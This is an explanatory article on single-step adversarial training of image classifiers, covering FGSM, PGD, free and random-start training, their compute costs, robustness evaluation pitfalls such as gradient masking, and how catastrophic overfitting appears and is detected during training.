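# Single-step adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting in vision and language models

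## Adversarial training and the cost of its inner search

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. At each training step, an algorithm searches for small changes to the inputs that raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the changed inputs. A thorough search multiplies the compute needed for training several times, while a search that uses a single gradient computation only about doubles it. Single-step training can produce a network nearly as robust as one trained with the thorough search. However, it can also fail abruptly partway through training, when the network stays robust to the attack it trains on but loses its robustness to stronger ones. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, although developers now also train language models with related attacks that need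 little compute.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph with a pattern too faint to see, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified it differently.

Any study of such attacks must set a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which limits how much the attacker may change. This budget caps the norm of the changes, a single number for their overall size. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change. The l2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

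A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value at once by up to 8 levels, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs used in most of this research, has 3,072 values per image. Changing them all by 8 levels gives an l2 length of about 1.74 when values are scaled from 0 to 1. A common l2 budget for these images is 0.5, which is too small for that change but would allow a single value to change by 127 levels.

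Shifts this small matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is about 96m, as much as switching 96 values of average weight from black to full brightness. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, so training needs to search for harmful shifts.

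The budget should be small enough that the right answer stays the same, but the usual budget is a convention and doesn't guarantee this. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that a strong attack had altered within 8/255. From this small trial, they estimated that about a tenth of the altered images no longer fit their original label. A perfect score at that budget may therefore be the wrong goal.

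### A minimum over a maximum

The standard statement of the problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input drawn from the data D, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging allowed change to each input. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss under these changes. The formula is appealing because it isn't tied to a particular attack. If the loss is small at the true maximum, it is small for every change within the budget.

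Adversarial training takes the maximum loss for each input before averaging, so each input needs its own search, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. The perturbations found also become outdated, because every weight update changes the loss that the search maximizes.

Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for networks of useful size. The loss has many peaks as δ varies, and a search that moves uphill can stop at a low one. *Reluplex* (2017) shows that checking even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the networks grow. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) extends this hardness result to the search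 for the worst change inside a box, which is the search at issue here. Even a guaranteed approximation can be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, when a change is measured by the sum of the sizes of its entries, no efficient method can bound the smallest fooling change to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

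These theorems concern the worst case, so approximate searches may still usually do well. Mądry and colleagues ran a gradient search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The search reached peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that a long search gets close to the maximum, though it doesn't rule out an isolated higher peak that gradients never lead to.

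Training then updates the weights on the altered input as if it were an ordinary example. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses when δ maximises the loss. If δ is a poor approximation of the maximiser, the theorem no longer justifies the update, which may lower the loss at δ while leaving it high for other perturbations within the budget.

### One step: FGSM

The cheapest search pretends that the loss is a straight line. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, the list of slopes saying how fast the loss rises as each value rises. For small changes,

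$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Each term of the sum involves only its own δᵢ, which may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The largest total therefore comes from making each term as large as possible by itself: +ε where the slope is positive, −ε where it is negative. This gives

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g),$$

with a predicted rise in loss of ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. For an input of three values with slopes 0.5, −2 and 0.1, the changes are +ε, −ε and +ε, and the predicted rise is 2.6ε. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. A final clip keeps every value within the valid brightness range. (With an l2 budget the same argument gives a step along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.)

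If the gradient is constant throughout the budget, FGSM finds the true maximum. It is also exact for logistic regression, a two-class model whose loss always rises as a linear score falls, so the best direction never changes. On such a model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to raise the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε at a quarter of the brightness range. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the input moves, and it can change more over a longer step. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM gives results close to those of longer searches when the budget is small, but that training on it at large budgets gave no robustness to those searches.

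### Several steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, checks the slope again as it goes. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. Researchers write PGD-k for a version with k steps, which works like this inside training:

1. Start from a random δ inside the budget, or from zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α·sign(g) to δ, where the step size α is smaller than ε.
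4. Clip every entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from 2 until k steps are done, then update the weights on x + δ.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and 7 steps of 2 levels each. If the change to one colour value starts at +3 and the slope stays positive, the change moves to +5, +7 and then +9, which clipping reduces to +8. If the slope turns negative there, the next step moves the change back to +6. FGSM moves the value straight to the edge of the budget using only the slope at the original image, and has no later step to correct a mistake.

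### Counting passes

Training compute can be measured in pairs of passes through the network, with a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute gradients. Ordinary training needs one pair per batch of inputs. FGSM training needs two, one to build the attack and one to update the weights, so a run through the data takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs (Wong, Rice and Kolter, *Fast Is Better than Free*, 2020). PGD-k training needs k + 1 pairs, k for the search and one for the update. With k = 7, it takes eight times as much compute as ordinary training and four times as much as FGSM training.

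The measured slowdown is slightly smaller than the simple count predicts. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 for PGD-7, a ratio of 6.9 where the count predicts 8. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their times give a ratio of 2.5 for PGD-2, where the count predicts 3. One reason is that a search step needs only the gradient at the input, so it can skip the gradients for the weights. For this reason, Bartoldson and colleagues put a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times an ordinary one, where the simple count gives eleven. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed FGSM training at 1,996 seconds and PGD training at 6,954 in a single codebase, a ratio of about 3.5.

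The inner search adds computation only during training. The finished network runs exactly as an ordinary one does, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. But the search multiplies the computation for the whole training run, and robust networks need large runs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and it still misclassified about a quarter of the test images under a strong attack. At that scale, developers are tempted to cut the search to one step.

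### Measuring what the training achieved

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so it depends on which attack is used. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The three attacks were run on the same weights with the same perturbation budget and differed only in how thoroughly they searched.

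An attack reports the worst change it found, which may not be the worst change possible. Any attack therefore gives a lower bound on the true adversarial loss and an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They reduced the measured robust accuracy of one published defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 75% to 0% by replacing the original test with a better search.

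This is why the strength of the testing attack matters more than that of the training attack. Training with a weak attack can still produce a robust network, and a strong test will confirm it. A strong training attack cannot make up for a weak test, because the test is the only evidence of the network's robustness. The worst choice is to test with the attack used in training, since the network may have adapted to that particular attack. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly 0% while accuracy under FGSM can rise above accuracy on unaltered images.

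Adding steps to an attack does not always make it a strong test, because the model's gradients may no longer point to adversarial examples that still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it makes the model look robust because gradient attacks fail. It can happen when a network gives its answer a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 79.7% under a gradient search on the usual loss but 40.2% under better attacks.

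Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list several signs that a defence masks gradients. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, random guessing may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size may still fail on some inputs. Another sign is that attacks built without access to the model beat attacks built with it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, saw this in an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks. A one-step attack computed on the network itself caused an error rate of 26.6%, while one computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. Of nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined from a single 2018 conference, seven depended on masked gradients. The problem was common enough that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues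 (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in response, has become the standard test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so they cannot be badly tuned, and counts an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, halving it when progress stalls; one of these uses a loss that does not vanish when the network is very confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients, so masking gradients does not stop it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One network had 89.5% accuracy against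 the first attack alone but 0.0% against all four. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network only slightly, to 44.0%.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test for new defences, and its score is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Even so, it can be far below the PGD score. In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, a one-step method called ELLE averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack over three CIFAR-10 runs. The AutoAttack scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one run failed badly, and PGD revealed much less of that failure.

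## How to train an image classifier with one gradient step

Three methods train an image classifier with one attack step per weight update. Plain FGSM training starts each attack from the unaltered image. Free training starts from the perturbation left by the previous update, and computes the attack gradient and the weight gradient in the same backward pass. FGSM training with a random start begins each attack from the image plus random noise. The plain version is the oldest, and researchers long dismissed it because networks trained this way failed against multi-step attacks. The other two methods, from 2019 and 2020, changed researchers' view of single-step training, at least for small perturbation budgets.

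### Plain FGSM training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of unaltered and altered inputs, with equal weight on each. For every batch, the procedure is:

1. Run the batch forward and backward through the network. Keep the gradients for the inputs and those for the weights.
2. Move every input value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Run the altered batch forward and backward, and keep the gradients for the weights.
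4. Update the weights with the average of the two sets of weight gradients. Discard the altered inputs.

Later versions usually leave out the unaltered half and update on the altered inputs alone. Both versions treat the altered input as fixed during the update, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its derivative doesn't show how the attack would change with the weights.

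Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range. The error rate on FGSM-altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had an error rate of 1.14% on ordinary digits without adversarial training, and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. The altered digits seem to have kept the larger network from memorising its training data. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, it still gave its wrong answer an average probability of 81.4%.

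They measured robustness only with the one-step attack. Digits altered to fool the undefended network caused an error rate of 19.6% in the adversarially trained network, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by digits altered to fool the adversarially trained network itself. In hindsight, this looks like a warning, because such a gap is one of the signs of gradient masking, although 1.7 percentage points is weak evidence.

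The evidence was much stronger on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered half the images in each training batch with a one-step attack that pushes an image towards the class the network considers least likely. Under that attack, at budgets from 2 to 16 levels, the trained network classified about 74% of images correctly, compared with 27% to 31% for an undefended network. Training made almost no difference against a stronger attack that repeated the step in small increments up to 16 levels, with accuracy of 1.5% for the trained network and 0.7% for the undefended one.

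Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network trained on FGSM examples could classify them more accurately than unaltered images, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the pattern it adds can reveal the label, and a network can learn to recognise that pattern. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or an attack that doesn't use the correct label. They also found traces of label leaking in the 2014 digit network, for 79 of 10,000 test digits.

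### Free training

One backward pass can compute the gradients for the weights and for the input together. PGD training uses only one of the two each time. Shafahi and colleagues use both:

1. Before training starts, set the perturbation δ to zero.
2. Take a batch and add δ to it. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both the weight gradients and the input gradients.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradients.
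4. Add ε·sign(input gradient) to δ, and clip every entry back to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the same batch has had m updates.
6. Move on to the next batch, keeping δ as it is.

Each update takes one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary training, hence the name. Replaying the batch lets the attack build up, so by the eighth update δ has already taken seven steps on the same images. The attack is always slightly out of date, because each step uses a gradient computed just before the latest weight update. It is even cruder on the first update of a new batch, when δ was made for other images.

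With m replays of each batch, an epoch (one run through the training data) contains m times as many updates, which would multiply the training time. Shafahi and colleagues therefore divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates the same. With m = 4, for example, 92 epochs of ordinary training become 23 epochs with four updates on each batch.

The choice of m is a compromise. A larger value gives the attack more steps on each image, but the network goes through the whole collection fewer times and may forget what it learned from earlier batches. Shafahi and colleagues measured this cost by replaying batches in ordinary training, with no attack. Small values of m did little harm, and even with m = 16 accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images stayed above the 87.25% of a PGD-7-trained network. With the attack switched on, at 8/255, they obtained these results:

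| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

As m increases, robustness stops improving at about m = 8, while accuracy on unaltered images keeps falling. At m = 8, free training slightly exceeded the robust accuracy of PGD-7 in about a seventh of the time, and the result was stable over five runs. On ImageNet at 2/255, m = 4 worked best, with 43.4% accuracy under a 100-step attack, compared with 36.3% for m = 2 and 40.0% for m = 8. The best m depends on the data, so developers have to find it by trial.

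### FGSM with a random start

Free training and plain FGSM training use nearly the same attack step, yet only free training produced networks that resisted PGD. Wong and colleagues looked for the difference that mattered. A perturbation made for one batch is hardly a sensible starting point for the next, so they suspected that free training worked simply because its attack didn't start from zero. Their recipe replaces the leftover perturbation with noise:

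1. Draw δ at random, with each entry uniform between −ε and ε.
2. Run x + δ forward and backward, and keep only the input gradients.
3. Add α·sign(input gradient) to δ, and clip every entry back to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Run the new x + δ forward and backward, and update the weights. Discard δ.

The recipe reuses no computation, so each update takes two forward and two backward passes. Wong and colleagues recommend a step size α of 1.25ε, which is 10 levels when the budget ε is 8 levels. If the change to a colour value starts at +3 and the slope is positive, the step takes it to +13 and clipping brings it back to +8. If the slope is negative, it ends at −7, inside the budget. On average, five in eight values end at the edge of the budget with this step size. A step of 16 levels would take every value to the edge, wherever it started. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later argued that the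 random start helps mainly by making the average perturbation shorter.

Tramèr and colleagues had already used random starts in 2017. They moved every pixel value up or down at random by half the budget and then took a step of half the budget, so each value ended at −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues compared that version with their own on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range and ten runs each. The 2017 version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed completely. Drawing the start from the whole budget raised the average to 72.9%. Adding a full-size step raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point, but the full-size step did not help without the wider start.

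### The effect of the start and the step size

Wong and colleagues changed one part of the training method at a time on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They trained an 18-layer network and tested it with a 50-step PGD attack from ten random starting points per image. All the runs below use a cyclic learning rate and half-precision arithmetic to speed up training.

| Training | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
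|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, start from previous batch's δ | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 8/255 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | several steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

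The second row supports their hypothesis because a leftover perturbation works almost as well as noise, even without free training's shared backward pass or replays. The two runs at 0.00% overfitted catastrophically. Both had some of the highest accuracies on unaltered images in the table, so that measure would not have exposed the failure. By stopping these runs just before the collapse, Wong and colleagues kept robust accuracy at 38.86% for the zero start and 40.38% for the 16-level step. Accuracy on unaltered images was then only about 71%, because training had ended early.

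The best step size is only slightly smaller than those that make training fail. Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, but steps above 11/255 gave 0%. Training also fails when the perturbation budget is too large. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked for budgets up to 6/255, and that a random start with the recommended step extended this to 9/255. At a budget of 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%. Free training also failed at larger budgets.

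Long training is another risk. In the guide to their code, *Fast adversarial training using FGSM*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2019) warn against training for many epochs with very small learning rates. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) ran the random-start recipe with 25 random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule of the kind common in PGD training, and every run collapsed before the 70th epoch. The recipe is therefore reliable only with a short schedule and a small budget, and even then each run is worth checking with PGD.

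Wong and colleagues described their method as just as effective as PGD training, which was fair when compared with the published PGD result of the time, 45.8% from Mądry and colleagues. However, Wong and colleagues' own PGD-7 run with the faster schedule reached 50.69%, 4.6 points above the best FGSM run. Li and colleagues found a similar gap on the same type of network, with 51.74% for PGD training and 46.14% for FGSM with a random start. On a wider network, the gap grew to almost 8 points.

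### An exact check on handwritten digits

Because FGSM is a weak attack, the trained networks' resistance to PGD could be due to gradient masking. Wong and colleagues addressed this possibility for one small case. They trained two small networks on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, one with FGSM and a random start and the other with 40-step PGD. They then used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to determine for each test digit whether any perturbation within a budget of 0.1 could change the network's prediction.

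The FGSM-trained network was provably robust on 96.8% of the test digits and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%. Their accuracies under a PGD attack of the same size were 97.53% and 97.66%, so the attack missed few vulnerable digits. The verification rules out gradient masking as the source of the FGSM network's robustness at that budget, which no attack could have done. But the verified budget is only a third of the training budget of 0.3. The exact calculation took too long to finish at 0.3, and it is infeasible for networks of the size used on CIFAR-10. The only evidence at 0.3 is the PGD test, in which the FGSM-trained network scored 88.77% and the PGD-trained one 89.90%.

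### Where the speed came from

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes. Earlier work had taken about 10 hours with free training and more than 80 hours with PGD. Only a small part of this speedup came from the one-step attack.

Much of the speedup came from the cyclic learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In a cyclic schedule, it rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, so the network can learn in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Half precision stores many of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which recent graphics processors handle faster. Both techniques came from DAWNBench, a competition for fast ordinary training, and both work with any form of adversarial training.

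With these techniques, Wong and colleagues measured how long each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy:

| Method | Epochs | Pairs of passes per image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 30 | 6.3 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 (10 runs through the data) | 80 | 17.4 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 80 | 17.5 |

The training times closely follow the number of passes. Free training lost its advantage over PGD because it gained less from the cyclic schedule and needed more updates. FGSM was less than three times as fast as either, but about a hundred times as fast as the original free training code, which took 674 minutes on the same hardware.

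The two techniques explain only part of the 72-fold cut in PGD training time, from about 3.5 days to just over an hour, that the guide to the code attributes to them. The number of epochs fell from 205 to 40, a factor of about five. The time per epoch fell by a factor of 14, but the original run also used a much wider network. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues timed the same network with and without half precision. Half precision cut FGSM training from 14.6 hours to 12.1 and free training from 52.2 hours to 38.8. These savings of 17% and 26% suggest that the smaller network accounted for most of the drop in time per epoch on CIFAR-10.

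### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared FGSM with free training, using a 50-layer network and the same 50-step test with ten restarts:

| Budget | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM, random start | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | FGSM, random start | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
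| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

The two methods are about equally robust, but free training is 3.5 to 5 points more accurate on unaltered images. FGSM's advantage in training time comes partly from two shortcuts that the free runs did not use: half precision, and smaller images in the early epochs. At the speed of the last epochs, which used larger images, all 15 epochs would have taken about 24 hours. When Wong and colleagues gave free training the same shortcuts and the same amount of computation, it reached at most 27.8% at 4/255. They had not tuned the shortcuts for free training, so it may be able to do better.

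They did not train a PGD network on ImageNet for comparison, but Shafahi and colleagues trained the same type of network with a two-step attack at 4/255 and obtained 36.3% accuracy under a 100-step test. That is about 6 points higher than the FGSM result in the table, although the tests differ slightly. Training took 10,435 minutes, compared with 3,016 for free training on the same machine. Free training of a 152-layer network reached 36.0%. It took about 2.4 times as long as free training of the 50-layer network, but was still faster than the two-step method. A larger network may therefore be a better use of a fixed amount of computation than a second attack step.

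### Comparing published times

These training times from 2019 and 2020 are not directly comparable between papers. Wong and colleagues compared their 12-minute FGSM run with a 785-minute free training run that Shafahi and colleagues had timed on other hardware with a wider network. When Wong and colleagues ran the free training code on their own machine, it took 674 minutes. Network size makes a larger difference. Li and colleagues timed FGSM with a random start at 12 minutes on an 18-layer network and 82 minutes on a wide 34-layer one, with almost the same robust accuracy (46.1% and 46.4%). On the wide network, free training took 359 minutes and reached 46.1%, while PGD training took 998 minutes and reached 54.1%.

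In 2026, Pan and Yao removed most of these differences by retraining the methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and schedule. The three one-step recipes took almost the same time. Under AutoAttack, plain FGSM training scored 37.3%, free training 44.3% and FGSM with a random start 43.1%. The score for plain FGSM training was probably not near zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images. The random-start scores had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs, compared with 0.2 for free training. PGD training scored 44.3%, or 50.5% with weights averaged over training. Several newer one-step methods come within a point of 50.5% in less than half the time.

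## Recognising the collapse during training

When catastrophic overfitting sets in, the metrics already computed during single-step training tend to improve. Accuracy under the training attack jumps, and accuracy on unaltered images often rises too. The loss of robustness is visible only under a stronger attack, run separately from training.

### A collapse on CIFAR-10

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and tracked it on test images. For most of the 30 epochs, the run looked healthy. Around epoch 23, three measures changed abruptly:

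| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly shifted point within the budget. At 1, the two gradients point the same way and the loss is close to a straight line, as FGSM assumes. Near 0, they are almost perpendicular, so the slope at the image is little help in predicting the slope a few brightness levels away. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single step did almost as much damage as the longer search, but after the collapse it did none. Plain FGSM runs at this budget ended with about 85% accuracy on unaltered images, slightly less than the 86.7% under attack.

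Wong and colleagues, who named the failure, saw PGD accuracy fall to 0% on the training images as well, so the network had overfitted to the training attack rather than to the images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines the failure as a sudden rise in accuracy under the training attack and a sudden fall in accuracy under a stronger attack, on both training and test data.

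They also found that FGSM does the most harm to a collapsed network at about 20% of its usual step length. With a budget of 8 levels, changing each pixel value by about 1.6 levels therefore fools the network more often than changing it by the full 8. In a healthy network, the full step does more harm.

### Inside the epoch

The collapse happens too quickly to follow with one measurement per epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, ran plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with three random seeds and saved the weights many times per epoch. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. In a run with checkpoints every 25 batches, PGD-10 accuracy fell over about 75 batches.

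Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and the PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

When Pan measured that cosine every 50 batches, it gave some warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. Measurements taken once per epoch gave no reliable warning. Pan also tried rising variance and rising correlation between successive values, which often signal an approaching tipping point, but they preceded only 3 of 11 collapses in an earlier set of runs. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was no better, since gaps of 15 points also appeared in healthy runs.

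A weak multi-step attack can miss the collapse. Under PGD with three steps of 2 levels each, accuracy rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the network. Pan attributes this to gradient masking, which stalls a short search before it finds the adversarial examples. The weak attack can move a value by only 6 levels in total, but this is probably not why it failed, because small changes do the most damage to a collapsed network.

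Images become vulnerable at different times during the collapse. Pan followed 1,000 validation images through it, and 16% of those that had resisted PGD-10 became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images on which the network had initially preferred the correct class by only a small margin. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48). However, monitoring these fragile images separately did not detect the collapse earlier than monitoring the average.

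Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had published a rougher timeline five years earlier. They restarted a run one epoch before its collapse and tested the network after each batch. It stayed robust for 140 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy reached zero by batch 392. During the decline, FGSM steps of different lengths all did similarly little harm, which suggests the attack's direction had become useless. The short step became the most damaging only later. The decline lasted about 250 batches, compared with Pan's 75, though Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli counted from the first sign of lost robustness and used a different learning rate schedule.

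Some collapses are much slower. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained with a single step of DeepFool, an attack that makes each change just large enough to cross the estimated boundary between classes. PGD-10 accuracy began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero only around epoch 65. An alarm triggered by a large drop within one epoch could miss such a decline.

### Earlier sightings

Researchers had seen the results of such failures before anyone recorded one in progress. Label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues reported in 2016, is probably one such result. Altering images with FGSM raised the accuracy of their FGSM-trained ImageNet network from 76.6% to between 86.2% and 88.7%, at budgets from 2 to 16 levels.

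*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the explanation that the network reads the label from the pattern FGSM adds, because the same effect appeared in its experiments with attacks that didn't use the true label. It argues that the effect is a natural result of one-step training, because moving in the gradient's direction lowers the loss over some range of small step sizes. The cause is still unclear, but the attack can't simply have become harmless on ImageNet, because that would have left accuracy near 76.6% instead of raising it by 10 points or more.

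A network that shows no label leaking may still not be robust. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with a step towards the least likely class, accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and 72% to 73% on altered ones. This small drop resembles ordinary, slightly imperfect robustness, but networks trained this way failed against iterative attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues worked out what had gone wrong in one of these networks. They pointed out that one-step training can reach a low loss in two ways: the network can become robust, or it can become a network on which the one-step attack works badly. Several measurements on ImageNet pointed to the second outcome:

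- In an undefended network of the same design, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. In the adversarially trained network, it reached 7%.
- The average cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 in the undefended network and 0.02 in the trained one.
- The gradients had not vanished. They were larger in the trained network, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10.
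- Attacks computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% in an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on the undefended network.

The last result matters most because a network that had only learned to resist a good attack would still produce perturbations that fool other networks.

Tramèr and colleagues then raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% with an attack that needs only one gradient computation. The attack uses half the perturbation budget for a random move and the other half for a gradient step. Two gradient steps without the random move raised the error rate to only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better start than the network's own gradient. On the undefended network, two gradient steps were the stronger attack, as usual, with an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0%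 for the random-start attack.

All this evidence comes from fully trained networks. It shows the same masked gradients that later researchers measured after a collapse, but it does not show whether the networks lost their robustness within an epoch or never developed it.

### When runs collapse

The perturbation budget matters most. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five networks with each method at each budget, without stopping early, and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten starting points. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The figures are average accuracies under attack:

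| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 45.90% | 0.00% | 43.16% | 18.50% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

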